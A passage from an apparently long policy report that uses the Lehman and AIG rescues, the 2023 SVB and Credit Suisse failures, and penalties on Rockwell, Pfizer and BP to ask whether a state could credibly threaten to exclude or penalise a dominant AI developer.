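By Friday 19 September the government was planning support for the whole financial system. Asked what it would cost, Paulson said "hundreds of billions" (PBS, 2008). On Monday he had told reporters that he didn't take lightly putting taxpayers' money at risk for an institution. Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program in early October, and later that month the Treasury used it to buy shares in the largest banks. It bought shares in stronger and weaker banks alike, so the support did little to distinguish the careful banks from the others. By December 2012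 the programme had paid out $418 billion, some of it to AIG.

Paulson's public statements were too carefully worded for the AIG rescue to count as a simple broken promise. He refused public money for Lehman, as he had said he would, but left himself free to rescue other firms. On AIG, he described the private talks but did not mention that the government was unwilling to let the company go bankrupt if they failed. The government's position changed within a day, without any amendment to the law.

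### Whether the Federal Reserve could have saved Lehman

Bernanke and other officials have said they wanted to save Lehman but had no legal way to. Bernanke said in a speech at Jackson Hole that the firm didn't have enough collateral (assets it could pledge as security) for the loan it needed. The Federal Reserve couldn't lend without security, he said, so the failure was "unfortunately, unavoidable".

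*The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (Ball, 2016), by the economist Laurence Ball, argues that the Federal Reserve did have the legal authority to support Lehman, and that a belief that it lacked this authority was not why it held back. Ball examined interviews, documents and emails gathered by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission and the bankruptcy court's examiner, both of which could compel evidence. *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support* (Ball, 2018), a chapter of his later book, reports that officials discussed possible support for Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but said almost nothing about collateral or legal authority, raising those points only afterwards.

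Ball's alternative explanation is political. In a passage that Niepelt quotes in *Could the Fed have Rescued Lehman Brothers?*, Ball identifies Treasury Secretary Paulson as the main decision-maker, although Paulson had no legal authority over the Federal Reserve's loans. Ball finds support for the common theory that strong opposition to bailouts influenced Paulson. He also argues that officials worried about a Lehman failure but did not foresee how much damage it would do.

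Financial Advisor's *Let's Put the Lehman Bailout Debate to Rest* calls almost all the claims on Ball's side of the debate wrong, and asks whether Lehman was solvent, meaning whether its assets were worth more than its debts. If it wasn't, a loan might only have delayed the bankruptcy and left the public with part of the loss.

The Federal Reserve's handling of AIG supports Ball's reading of the law. The statute required security "to the satisfaction" of the lending Reserve Bank, and the Federal Reserve told GAO that the Reserve Bank could decide the amount and value of that security. One official said it could range from shares to "anything with value". The Federal Reserve lent to AIG even though private bankers thought the company needed far more than it was worth. Given that discretion, the law seems unlikely to have been the decisive obstacle to lending to Lehman. However, AIG could pledge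 valuable businesses, and it repaid the loan.

The missing discussion of Lehman's collateral is weaker evidence for Ball's case because GAO also found no record of how the New York Fed had decided that its loan to AIG was properly secured. Officials said they had understood the evidence at the time and had not needed to assemble it formally. The omission still gives Ball some support, because the records of the Lehman discussions are extensive and cover other aspects of a loan in detail.

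Paulson's remarks on 15 September give some support to both sides. He told reporters that the government needed new powers to wind down non-bank firms such as Lehman. But when they asked why he had refused help, he said using public money would not have been appropriate, and didn't say it would have been illegal.

On balance, Ball's explanation fits the evidence from the time better, and it also makes the case more relevant to exclusion. If the law had prevented a rescue, Lehman would show that a legal limit can make a state refuse one. Ball argues that officials had a choice. If so, the case shows that a state can refuse to rescue a large and important firm when a rescue is unpopular and officials underestimate the damage. Neither condition is a reliable basis for a threat of exclusion, and the officials who let Lehman fail abandoned the policy once they saw the consequences.

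### From $85 billion to $182 billion

The first loan didn't stabilise AIG. By late 2008 its debt to the New York Fed had grown so large that rating agencies might downgrade the company again, which would have triggered further demands for cash. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury replaced part of the loan with other support. GAO's account of the commitments gives the following total:

| Commitment to AIG | Billions of dollars |
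|---|---|
| New York Fed credit line, after its limit fell from $85 billion | 60.0 |
| New York Fed loan to buy mortgage securities from AIG's insurers | 22.5 |
| New York Fed loan to buy the debt that AIG's swaps covered | 30.0 |
| Treasury purchase of AIG shares, November 2008 | 40.0 |
| Treasury commitment to buy more shares, April 2009 | 29.8 |
| **Total** | **182.3** |

These amounts are limits, and AIG didn't use all of the money available. Much of the money went to the firms on the other side of AIG's contracts, so AIG was the main beneficiary only in a formal sense.

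The clearest example is the purchase of the debt that AIG's swaps covered. The New York Fed lent $24.3 billion to a new company called Maiden Lane III, and AIG put in $5 billion. Maiden Lane III bought the debt from the banks that held it, and in return the banks cancelled their swaps. The banks also kept the cash that AIG had already given them as security, which together with the purchase price equaled the debt's full face value. This ended the demands for cash, but the banks lost nothing by having relied on AIG.

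The Federal Reserve's governors had approved the plan expecting the New York Fed to negotiate discounts. GAO found that the New York Fed's attempts varied. New York Fed officials said they had little bargaining power and would have struggled to get every bank to agree. The government had already lent tens of billions of dollars to keep AIG out of bankruptcy, so it could hardly threaten to let the company default on the banks. Geithner later told the Oversight Panel that full payment was necessary to stop a panic.

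The panel thinks the government gave up more leverage than it had to. Under bankruptcy rules, AIG's creditors would have shared the losses with its shareholders. The rescue instead protected risky contracts as if they were ordinary savings deposits. Some of those who benefited were pension funds and insurance customers, whom taxpayers might have chosen to help. Others were sophisticated investors who had gambled and had no reason to expect full payment if AIG failed.

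The public got its money back from AIG. The government sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, and the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Receives Payment From Its Final Sale of AIG Common Stock* reports an overall gain of $22.7 billion above the $182.3 billion committed. Of that gain, $17.7 billion went to the Federal Reserve and $5.0 billion to the Treasury, according to a separate U.S. Treasury summary. As late as June 2010, the Congressional Budget Office had expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion.

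The gain does not prove that the rescue was a good bet when the government made it. Private lenders had refused the risk, and a large loss still seemed likely in the 2010 forecast, nearly two years later. But if officials remember AIG as a rescue that made money, they may expect B, the cost of rescuing the next dominant firm, to be low, and find refusal even harder to justify.

### Whether the harsh terms kept some discipline

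Charging the rescued firm heavily could preserve some of the deterrent even if nobody believed the government would let the firm fail. In the earlier worked example, a rescue that cost a developer about a ninth of what exclusion would cost was enough to make it comply. AIG's shareholders lost most of what a refusal would have cost them. The share price had fallen from $22.76 to $12.14 in the week before Lehman's failure, and it closed at $3.31 on 24 September, after the full terms of the rescue became public. Bankruptcy would probably have reduced it to zero. Much of that fall reflected AIG's own condition rather than the rescue's terms, but a shareholder deciding how much risk to tolerate would care about the total loss.

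Starr International, one of AIG's largest investors, sued the government over the terms in 2011. It argued that section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to charge interest but not to take ownership of a borrower. Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005, controlled Starr. More than 274,000 other shareholders joined the suit, and the claim exceeded $40 billion by the time the trial court ruled.

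After a 37-day trial, Wheeler agreed. He found that the Federal Reserve had never before demanded shares in exchange for a section 13(3) loan and that it had charged Citibank and Morgan Stanley only 3.25 to 3.5 percent interest. He thought AIG was less to blame for the crisis than some other major firms, and that even concern about moral hazard did not justify treating it so much more severely. But he awarded the shareholders nothing because the government had caused them no economic loss. Without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless.

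The appeals court cancelled the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was right. Chief Judge Sharon Prost (2017), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, held that any claim over the government's stake belonged to AIG, not to its shareholders. AIG's board had already declined to sue. The court also said it did not endorse Wheeler's disputed findings of fact, so his comparison between AIG and other firms has limited legal weight. In March 2018, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

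The government therefore kept its profit, and the courts left open whether it had been entitled to take the shares. Wheeler was troubled that, by his own reasoning, the government could impose almost any terms on a rescued company without having to pay damages, if the company would otherwise have been worthless. This helps a state that wants rescue terms to be harsh. But a firm that doesn't know whether harsh terms are legal, or whether it will face them at all, has less reason to take them into account beforehand. AIG's managers in 2005 had little reason to expect that a Federal Reserve loan would take 79.9 percent of the company from its owners, because no section 13(3) loan had ever come with such terms.

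The penalty also missed some of the people whose decisions had caused the problem. Willumstad had only recently become chief executive when he met Geithner in July 2008. AIG had stopped adding the most troublesome swaps three years earlier, so his dismissal punished him for risks taken before he was in charge. Charles Goodhart argued that managers respond more to the threat of losing their jobs than to the closure of their firm. If so, the threat has to apply to those who take the risks while they are still at the firm.

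The terms didn't stay harsh either. The New York Fed had set a high interest rate to encourage AIG to repay quickly. Within two months it had to cut the rate, because the interest was adding to the strain on the company, and it extended the repayment period from two years to five. A penalty heavy enough to deter a firm may be too heavy for that firm to survive, and a government that has decided on a rescue will then have a reason to relax it. The government's stake in AIG did not create this problem, because it cost the company no cash. A state penalizing a dominant AI developer would have the same reason to take ownership from shareholders instead of charging the company high interest.

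Creditors faced no comparable penalty and received full payment. In 2010 AIG's credit rating was five levels higher than it would have been without government support. The Oversight Panel reported that markets had taken the rescue as a sign of a wider guarantee for too-big-to-fail firms. Lenders who believe this have little reason to charge a reckless firm more or to ask what risks it is taking. The same would be true of an AI developer's lenders and suppliers if they expected the state to pay its debts to them. In 2010 Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's power to lend to individual companies, partly to persuade creditors not to count on another rescue.

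## Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse: the post-2008 promises tested in 2023

After the 2008 crisis, governments changed their laws so that they could refuse the next rescue. Two bank failures in March 2023, nine days apart, tested those changes. American officials protected every depositor of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), including those with uninsured deposits, but let the shareholders lose their money. The Swiss government set aside its plan to make Credit Suisse's owners and creditors bear the bank's losses, and instead supported a sale to UBS, a larger Swiss bank.

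### What lawmakers changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bars the Federal Reserve from making an emergency loan designed to save one failing company, as it had done for AIG. Emergency loans must now come from a programme open to a broad group of borrowers, and the Treasury secretary must approve it. A Federal Reserve rule from 2015 sets the minimum at five eligible borrowers. That rules out a private deal with one bank among thousands, but there are only about five frontier AI developers, so a programme that met the minimum could cover all of them.

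The Act also created the orderly liquidation authority, which lets the government take over a failing financial company, dismiss its managers and run the company until it is sold or closed. Shareholders and creditors bear the losses, and other large financial companies pay if that isn't enough. Large banks must write "living wills", plans for how they could fail without a rescue. Regulators in several countries also require the biggest banks to issue bonds that the authorities can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails, so that investors bear losses that would otherwise fall on taxpayers.

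In terms of the earlier worked example, the lending ban raises R, what the state loses by going back on its word. Lawmakers intended the other three measures to lower F, the damage a failure would do.

### Whether investors believed it

Lenders charge a bank less if they expect the state to rescue it. If the post-2008 reforms had weakened that expectation, the largest banks should have had to pay more to borrow.

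A rise in borrowing costs could also mean that a bank had become more likely to fail. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) built a model of six large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, to separate the two explanations. They fitted it to the banks' accounts and to the market prices of their debt, shares and share options. Share and option prices help to show how likely a bank is to become insolvent, while debt prices also depend on whether creditors expect the government to protect them if it does.

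A simplified version of the reasoning is

s ≈ d × n × L,

where s is the extra interest creditors demand, d is the yearly chance of insolvency, n is the chance that the government then refuses a bailout, and L is the share of their money that creditors would lose without one. Anyone who knows s and can estimate d and L can work out n.

Before 2008, market prices implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let a large bank fail without a bailout, according to the American Economic Association's research summary *Still too big to fail?* (2025). That chance rose to around 10 percent after the crisis and eventually to as much as 20 percent. The estimated chance of a bailout still averaged about 87 percent. Berndt and colleagues also found that, after allowing for insolvency risk, the banks paid roughly 170 percent more for wholesale debt (money borrowed from professional investors)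 than before the crisis.

The two results are compatible, although the second sounds much more impressive. Suppose d is 1 percent and L is 50 percent. Creditors demand an extra 0.025 percentage points of interest when n is 5 percent, and 0.065 points when n is 13 percent. This extra cost rises by 160 percent even though creditors still expect a bailout almost nine times in ten.

In the worked example, a developer complied only if the chance of exclusion was at least one third. Even the highest estimate for the banks is below that. The comparison is loose because the example used invented figures and the estimates concern losses to creditors, while owners can lose heavily even in a rescue, as AIG's did.

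The direction of the change is better established than its size. In an early version of the work, which Duffie described in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, the chance of a bailout fell from 65 percent to 20 percent. In the published version, it started much higher and fell much less, so the estimates must depend heavily on the modelling. There is evidence from other methods of a change in the same direction. Falasconi (2026) estimated default risk from share options and compared it with the price of insurance against default. Default risk returned to its pre-crisis level after 2010, but the price of insurance stayed high, which implies that creditors expected to lose more in a default. Acharya and Anginer found that the interest large financial firms paid responded less to risk than that of small ones before the reforms took effect, but they found no such difference after 2012.

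The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2021), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, also concluded that markets appeared to see the reforms as credible. It judged that capital requirements, loss-absorbing debt, closer supervision and new procedures for handling failed banks had made banks more resilient and brought society a net benefit, although gaps remained. The FSB had helped to design many of these reforms, so it was partly evaluating its own work. It also cited the pandemic as a test of the banks' resilience, but governments were supporting whole economies at the time, so the pandemic was a poor test of whether they would refuse to help banks.

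None of this research could show what a government would do when a large bank failed. Zhu told the Australian National University (ANU, 2025) that the study's data ended in 2022. Duffie had written in his earlier note that it was still unclear whether governments would have the resolve to impose losses on creditors the next time a systemically important bank nearly failed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

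SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, and once customers learned of the losses, they tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Regulators closed the bank on Friday 10 March 2023.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. For SVB, this could have left uninsured depositors with losses. The law allows an exception if the usual approach would endanger the financial system. On Sunday the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended the exception, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it after consulting the President. In a joint statement, the Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) said depositors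 would have all their money on Monday, to strengthen public confidence in the banking system. Depositors of Signature Bank, which New York's regulator had closed that day, received the same protection.

Yellen had already distinguished between customers and investors. She said of the 2008 rescues, "We're not going to do that again", but added that officials were concerned about depositors, the Kiowa County Press reported. The announcement kept to that distinction by giving shareholders and some bondholders no protection. Senior managers lost their jobs. Sidley's *Federal Banking Regulators Announce Full Deposit Insurance Coverage of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the FDIC moved the business into a temporary bank under its own control. Other banks would pay a special charge to cover any loss to the insurance fund from protecting uninsured depositors. Officials could therefore say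 that taxpayers would lose nothing, but banks that had avoided SVB's mistakes had to contribute.

Officials kept their promise that owners and managers would lose, but broke their promise to enforce the $250,000 limit on deposit insurance, which is supposed to give large depositors a reason to choose a safe bank.

At a Senate hearing that Thursday, James Lankford of Oklahoma asked Yellen whether depositors at small banks in his state would get the same protection. She replied that they would only if officials decided that the bank's failure threatened the wider system. A business with a large deposit therefore had a reason to move it to a bank whose failure would do more damage. Similarly, if a state protected customers only when a dominant AI developer failed, the guarantee would help that developer win customers from smaller ones and become more dominant.

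Regulators had not treated SVB as a globally important bank, and they judged it systemic only after it had failed. A state that listed dominant AI developers could likewise discover, only after a company failed, that it had left a systemic one off the list.

The Federal Reserve formally complied with the lending ban. On the same Sunday, it announced a new programme to lend to banks generally, accepting government bonds as security at face value even if their market price had fallen. Dodd-Frank allowed this because the programme was not tailored to one failing firm. But it gave the most help to banks that had made the same bet as SVB, which is the kind of untargeted support that Farhi and Tirole warned about.

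### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a fuller test because it was on the international list of systemically important banks, so the reforms applied to it in full. Swiss regulators had prepared a resolution plan under which shareholders would have lost their investment and bondholders would have become the owners of a recapitalised bank.

On Sunday 19 March 2023, after months of withdrawals, the Swiss government announced the sale of Credit Suisse to UBS. It promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses and provided a public liquidity backstop of up to 100 billion francs, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. UBS later ended both arrangements.

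Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter explained the decision in a newspaper interview a few days later. She said the plan was legally possible, but carrying it out would have done considerable economic damage. She had concluded that a state could not simply wind up a global bank under such a plan. Her reasoning closely matches time inconsistency. Switzerland had the law and the loss-absorbing debt, but when the time came, officials thought F was still too high. The timing made this worse, since SVB had failed nine days earlier and investors were already nervous about banks.

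A less charitable reading is that the plan could only have worked for a bank that failed in calm conditions, and large banks seldom do. Keller-Sutter herself told reporters in April 2026 that the Swiss rules had gaps, according to bluewin's *Federal Council reacts to CS disaster with stricter rules*. Other banks and their creditors had reason to draw the same conclusion in 2023.

Some creditors still took losses. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, cancelled about 16 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay high interest because the authorities can write them off in a crisis. Shareholders, however, received about 3 billion francs' worth of UBS shares. Investors normally expect shareholders to lose everything before bondholders lose anything, and the bondholders sued. The government's decision to arrange a sale had made it harder to leave shareholders with nothing, because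 a buyer has to pay something.

### Customers, owners and creditors

The two governments treated customers alike but differed over owners:

| | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Depositors | Lost nothing, even above the insurance limit | Lost nothing |
| Shareholders | No protection | About 3 billion francs in UBS shares |
| Bondholders | No protection for some unsecured holders | AT1 holders lost about 16 billion francs |
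| Managers | Senior managers dismissed | Bonuses cut or cancelled |
| Source of support for further losses | Other banks, through a special charge | UBS first, then the state for up to 9 billion francs |

The worked example shows why it matters whether a state can separate these groups. Let F again be 300, and suppose that 280 of it is harm to customers and the wider economy and 20 is the owners' loss. If the state can't save the customers without saving the owners, a full rescue costs 150, made up of 100 to keep the service running and 50 for breaking its word. The state prefers that to a loss of 300. But if it can keep the service running without saving the owners, the total cost is 100 plus the owners' 20, or 120. This is less than the 150 for a full rescue, so the threat to let the owners lose is believable, even though a threat to shut the firm down would not be.

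The calculation depends on what the state promised. If it promised only that a rule-breaking firm's owners would lose their investment, it can protect the customers without breaking its word, but not if it promised that the firm would get no help of any kind. SVB's depositors could not tell which kind of promise applied to them until the Sunday evening.

The separation is also easier for some firms than for others. The FDIC could run SVB because it had decades of practice taking over banks and could keep the staff and systems in place. Swiss officials had the legal power to do something similar with Credit Suisse, but did not trust that approach to work for a bank with large subsidiaries abroad. A state that wanted to keep an AI service running while the developer's owners took losses would need both the legal power and the practical ability to do so.

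Protecting customers still weakens discipline, because they have less reason to ask whether a supplier is safe. How much this matters depends on what they could have found out. A start-up with $1 million in the bank could hardly have audited SVB's bonds, though the investors who advised it might have. Professional buyers of AT1 bonds knew they were taking a risk for higher interest. Losses strengthen discipline more when they fall on people who could have assessed the danger and acted on it.

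### The penalties in court

As with AIG, courts were still deciding years later whether the government had been entitled to impose its penalties. Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2025 that the write-off of the AT1 bonds lacked a sufficient legal basis, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Federal Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling, so the write-off stands until that court decides.

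The Swiss government and FINMA say that buyers of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds should have known the conditions in the fine print, while bondholders argue that shareholders should have absorbed losses first. Khosa (2026), in *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, writes that the administrative court questioned whether the legal and contractual conditions for a total write-off existed. Pardeep Khosa's law firm, Withers, is organising claims for bondholders, so it has an interest in this reading. Japanese investors have also begun arbitration against Switzerland under a trade agreement. In July 2026, a US appeals court ruled against investors seeking about $370 million, holding that Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was immune (bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*).

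The government won a smaller dispute over bonuses. As part of the rescue, the finance ministry had cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse's top executives and cut them by 50 percent for the next level of management and 25 percent for the level below that. A lower court ruled in 2025 for 12 former employees, in a case that could have affected about 1,000. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in a judgment published on 15 October 2026, finding that existing banking law justified the cuts. The judges also rejected the idea that managers should get their bonuses once UBS no longer needed state support, because merely delaying the payments would create "perverse incentives".

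Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) welcomed the bonus ruling and asked what it might mean for the AT1 case. The lower courts had ruled against the authorities in both disputes, so the AT1 decision could also go in their favour. But the legal questions differ, and the bonus case depended on a law about pay at banks that receive state aid.

If the bondholders win, a future regulator will have to weigh the risk of a claim for billions before it writes off debt during a crisis. A state that wants AI investors to take a similar penalty seriously would be wise to specify in advance who would bear losses, in what order and on what grounds.

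### Switzerland's second attempt

The sale of Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, to UBS, its largest, solved the immediate problem. But a failure of UBS would be harder to resolve, because no other Swiss bank is big enough to absorb it.

The government's main response is a capital rule that in practice affects only UBS. Swiss banks can currently use debt to finance about half of their investment in foreign subsidiaries. If a bank values a subsidiary at 100 and has to sell it for 60 in a crisis, the parent loses 40 of its own capital and may be in danger itself, so it is reluctant to sell. A bill of April 2026 would require UBS to back these investments entirely with its shareholders' capital. The requirement would start at 65 percent and rise over seven years, according to Mondaq's *Too-big-to-fail Reforms* (2026). UBS could then sell subsidiaries without weakening the parent,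 and a state that could break up a failing bank in this way would face a lower F.

The upper house of parliament softened the proposal slightly in September 2026, voting 29 to 16 for 90 percent, as trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026) reported. A lower-house committee backed the same figure on 24 November. UBS would still need another $16 billion of capital, according to Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS* (2026), and has hinted that it might move abroad. As of early December, the full lower house was due to debate the bill on 16 December, and any changes it made could delay a decision into 2027.

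A second set of proposals, on which consultation ended in November, deals with misconduct before a bank fails. FINMA could intervene before a bank breaks the rules or is threatened with insolvency. It could also fine a bank that seriously broke the law up to 10 percent of its average annual operating income, according to Mondaq's *Federal Council Launches Consultation On Amendments To Banking Act And Liquidity Ordinance* (2026). The most senior or highest-paid managers of systemically important banks could have to give back bonuses. These penalties would fall on the people who took the risk, and the regulator could impose them without endangering the bank's customers.

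The government also wants to make permanent the liquidity backstop that it created by emergency law in 2023. The upper house's economic committee approved the plan in October 2026 with no votes against, but split over whether banks should pay for the backstop in advance (finanzen.ch's *Staatliche Liquiditätshilfe für systemrelevante Banken kommt gut an* (2026)). The majority wants to charge a fee to banks with substantial foreign business, currently only UBS. A minority objects that banks should not pay for support they have no legal right to receive. The same dispute could arise over an AI backstop that charged developers a fee but let the state refuse them cover. Legislators could specify that payment created no entitlement, but the government would find it harder to refuse a dominant developer that had paid for years.

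## Rockwell, Pfizer and BP: penalising suppliers the state depends on

Rockwell, Pfizer and BP were solvent, and the US government had months or years to decide how to punish them, whereas governments in the banking cases had only days to decide whether to save a failing firm. The US government relied on Rockwell for nuclear weapons parts, on Pfizer for medicines and on BP for fuel. Each company, or one of its subsidiaries, pleaded guilty to crimes. Rockwell retained the government's promise to pay its nuclear liabilities, Pfizer kept selling to the public health programmes, and BP was barred from new federal business for more than 15 months.

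### Rockwell at Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy (DOE) owned it and paid companies to run it, first Dow Chemical and then, from 1975 to 1989, Rockwell International. Federal agents raided the plant in June 1989. That September Rockwell sued the government, complaining that its contract required waste disposal that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Justice Department considered illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Sues U.S. on A-Plant Waste Disposal* (1989).

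In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under hazardous-waste laws and the Clean Water Act. The charges included keeping low-level radioactive waste in leaky boxes. In June a judge accepted the plea and the agreed fine of $18.5 million (Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell's $18.5-Million Fine Stands* (1992)). The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that, according to Rockwell, the Justice Department had supported DOE's view that environmental laws did not cover vital processes at the plant, and had done so until the month of the raid. If so, DOE, as Rockwell's customer, had encouraged the conduct that prosecutors later punished.

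A House subcommittee thought Rockwell had been punished too lightly and accused prosecutors of settling too quickly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. The Justice Department conceded that it had not handled the case perfectly but denied any institutional breakdown.

The plant's neighbours had separately sued Rockwell and Dow in 1990 over plutonium that had reached their land. In 2008 a judge ordered the two companies to pay $925 million (Claims Journal, *Former Rocky Flats Contractors Ordered to Pay $925 Million*, 2008). Of this, $725 million was compensation and the rest was exemplary damages, which punish a defendant. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2010, and the companies settled for $375 million in May 2016.

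Rockwell's share was $243.75 million, about 13 times its criminal fine. The liability had by then passed to a successor, Rockwell Automation, whose *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016) announced that DOE had authorised the settlement. The company said that its contract and federal law entitled it to be indemnified for the whole amount, and that it expected DOE to pay or reimburse it in full.

### Why the indemnity survived the conviction

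Under the Price-Anderson Act's separate rules for DOE contractors, DOE's indemnity had no exception for misconduct. DOE does not require these contractors to buy private insurance, so the government pays from the first dollar. Fultz (1987), in *Price-Anderson Act Nuclear Accident Liability Protection*, told Congress that a contractor that caused an accident through gross negligence or wilful misconduct remained legally liable, but that DOE would reimburse it for damages of up to $500 million. GAO's *DOE Management* later found that the indemnity applied "without regard to who caused the incident".

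Rockwell pleaded guilty to crimes involving waste storage and water pollution, while the neighbours sued over plutonium particles on their property. But the indemnity would still have applied even if they had sued over exactly the conduct that Rockwell admitted.

The terms were this generous to protect the public. The indemnity covers anyone who may be liable for a nuclear incident, so victims can be paid without first working out which company was at fault. Before 1988 DOE could choose which contracts to cover, and it included the indemnity only where a nuclear accident might do at least $60 million of damage. Congress then made cover compulsory for any contract with a nuclear risk, so DOE could no longer leave a contractor out. A Senate committee explained that protecting the public was important enough to remove the energy secretary's discretion.

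DOE had already paid in another case of alleged misconduct. Residents near a plant in Fernald, Ohio, accused its operator of negligence and wilful misconduct. In a 1989 trial run of the case, a jury proposed $136 million, including $55 million in punitive damages. DOE then paid $78 million to settle, according to its *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, and later paid another $20 million to settle a suit by workers and frequent visitors.

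### Why Congress chose fines

Congress had considered a way to punish contractors without harming victims. In June 1985 Keiki Kehoe, speaking for several environmental groups, proposed that DOE compensate the public in full and then sue any contractor whose negligence had caused an accident. Lawyers call this right of recovery subrogation. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) follows the proposal through three years of committee meetings. Brown wrote for a group of DOE contractors that wanted to keep the indemnity, but he documents the votes in detail.

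In October 1985 a senior DOE official told a Senate subcommittee that the department "would not object" to recovering money after gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Contractors began to oppose the proposal vigorously that month. By February 1986 DOE also opposed it, warning that such imprecise legal terms could lead contractors to withdraw.

Supporters argued that contractors would run the plants more safely if their own money was at risk. According to Fultz, opponents thought that companies would leave the weapons programme or charge more to stay, and that lawsuits over fault would delay payments to victims. In 1987 the nuclear insurers told the Senate that private insurance limited to gross negligence or wilful misconduct was very unlikely to develop.

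In July 1987 a House committee split 21 to 21 on an amendment that combined fines with recovery, and the full House rejected it by 226 to 193. A Senate committee had approved fines of up to $10 million for a nuclear incident, but dropped them after several contractors wrote that they were unwilling to continue on such terms and the energy secretary said he would recommend a veto of any bill with "severe" penalties. In March 1988 the full Senate voted 94 to 0 for fines of up to $100,000 a day for each violation, and set aside a recovery amendment by 53 to 41.

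A late change made that recovery amendment much milder than the original proposal by capping the government's claim at the contractor's award fee. Losing that fee was unlikely to bankrupt a grossly negligent contractor. DOE could also have paid the victims before suing, so a dispute over fault need not have delayed their compensation. The contractors' strongest remaining argument was that their fees were too low to justify any added risk. The government had few other companies to turn to, and lawmakers did not find out whether the contractors would have left.

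The government kept indemnifying its nuclear contractors after the Rocky Flats conviction. From 2001, House bills would have let the attorney general recover indemnity payments from contractors whose senior staff had committed intentional misconduct, but only up to the contractor's profit on the contract. Negotiators dropped even this limited provision from the final law in 2005. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) still recommended "broad and mandatory" cover, and later that year the department raised the indemnity to about $16.6 billion.

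Rocky Flats is the closest precedent for a company that breaks safety rules while a public backstop covers it, and the backstop paid. But Congress never tried recovery, and the narrow votes suggest that it had some chance. When the risk is not nuclear, DOE normally reimburses contractors for damage claims, but it refuses if managers acted wilfully, in bad faith or without prudent business judgement.

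### What the fines achieved

By January 1999, DOE had issued only 28 fines, totalling $1.995 million, or about $71,000 each. It had paid almost 50 times that total to settle the two Fernald cases. The department still called the fines a valuable tool, saying they had led it to define its safety requirements and made contractors more accountable for meeting them. But DOE was judging its own programme, and the small total could mean either that contractors behaved well or that DOE was reluctant to fine them.

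The 1988 law exempted some of the most important contractors from fines. It named seven, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. DOE defended the exemption by arguing that universities would not risk their endowments for this work. Congress ended the exemption in 2005 but limited a non-profit contractor's fines to the fees it earned under the contract in one year.

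DOE found it easier to replace Rockwell than to withdraw its indemnity. EG&G took over Rocky Flats, which remained government property. The change did not immediately bring good safety performance or strict penalties. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) reported that DOE rated EG&G "good" overall and awarded it slightly more than $1.7 million, despite significant deficiencies and marginal safety performance. Replacing an AI developer would be harder, because the developer normally owns its models and employs the people who understand them. A government would need rights to the models and the computers that run them before it could hire a new operator.

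In civilian nuclear power, one penalty reached managers without affecting the public's cover. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects plants and usually keeps its findings confidential. Trout describes how it got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sharing its unheeded warnings with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Unlike fines on a DOE contractor, this penalty did not depend on a government department that needed the company's work.

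### Pfizer and the subsidiary that took the exclusion

The law was much stricter with Pfizer than with Rockwell. Under the Social Security Act, the health department must exclude a company convicted of certain health-care felonies from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programmes for at least five years. Medicare mainly covers older people, and Medicaid covers people on low incomes. Because exclusion follows automatically from conviction, the rule resembles the commitment devices discussed earlier. Officials can waive the exclusion only in narrow circumstances, such as when a provider is a community's only source of an essential service.

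Pfizer promoted the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve because of safety concerns. On 2 September 2009 the Justice Department announced a $2.3 billion settlement, then its largest for health-care fraud. A subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., agreed to plead guilty to a felony, pay a fine of $1.195 billion and forfeit another $105 million. Pfizer itself agreed to pay $1 billion to settle civil claims about Bextra and three other drugs. It also signed a five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general on preventing further violations.

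The government excluded the subsidiary that pleaded guilty. CNN reported in 2010 that Pfizer had set up the subsidiary in March 2007, on the day Pfizer's lawyers and prosecutors agreed on a plea in an earlier kickback case, and that the subsidiary had never sold a drug. The government therefore applied the exclusion rule without interrupting any of Pfizer's sales.

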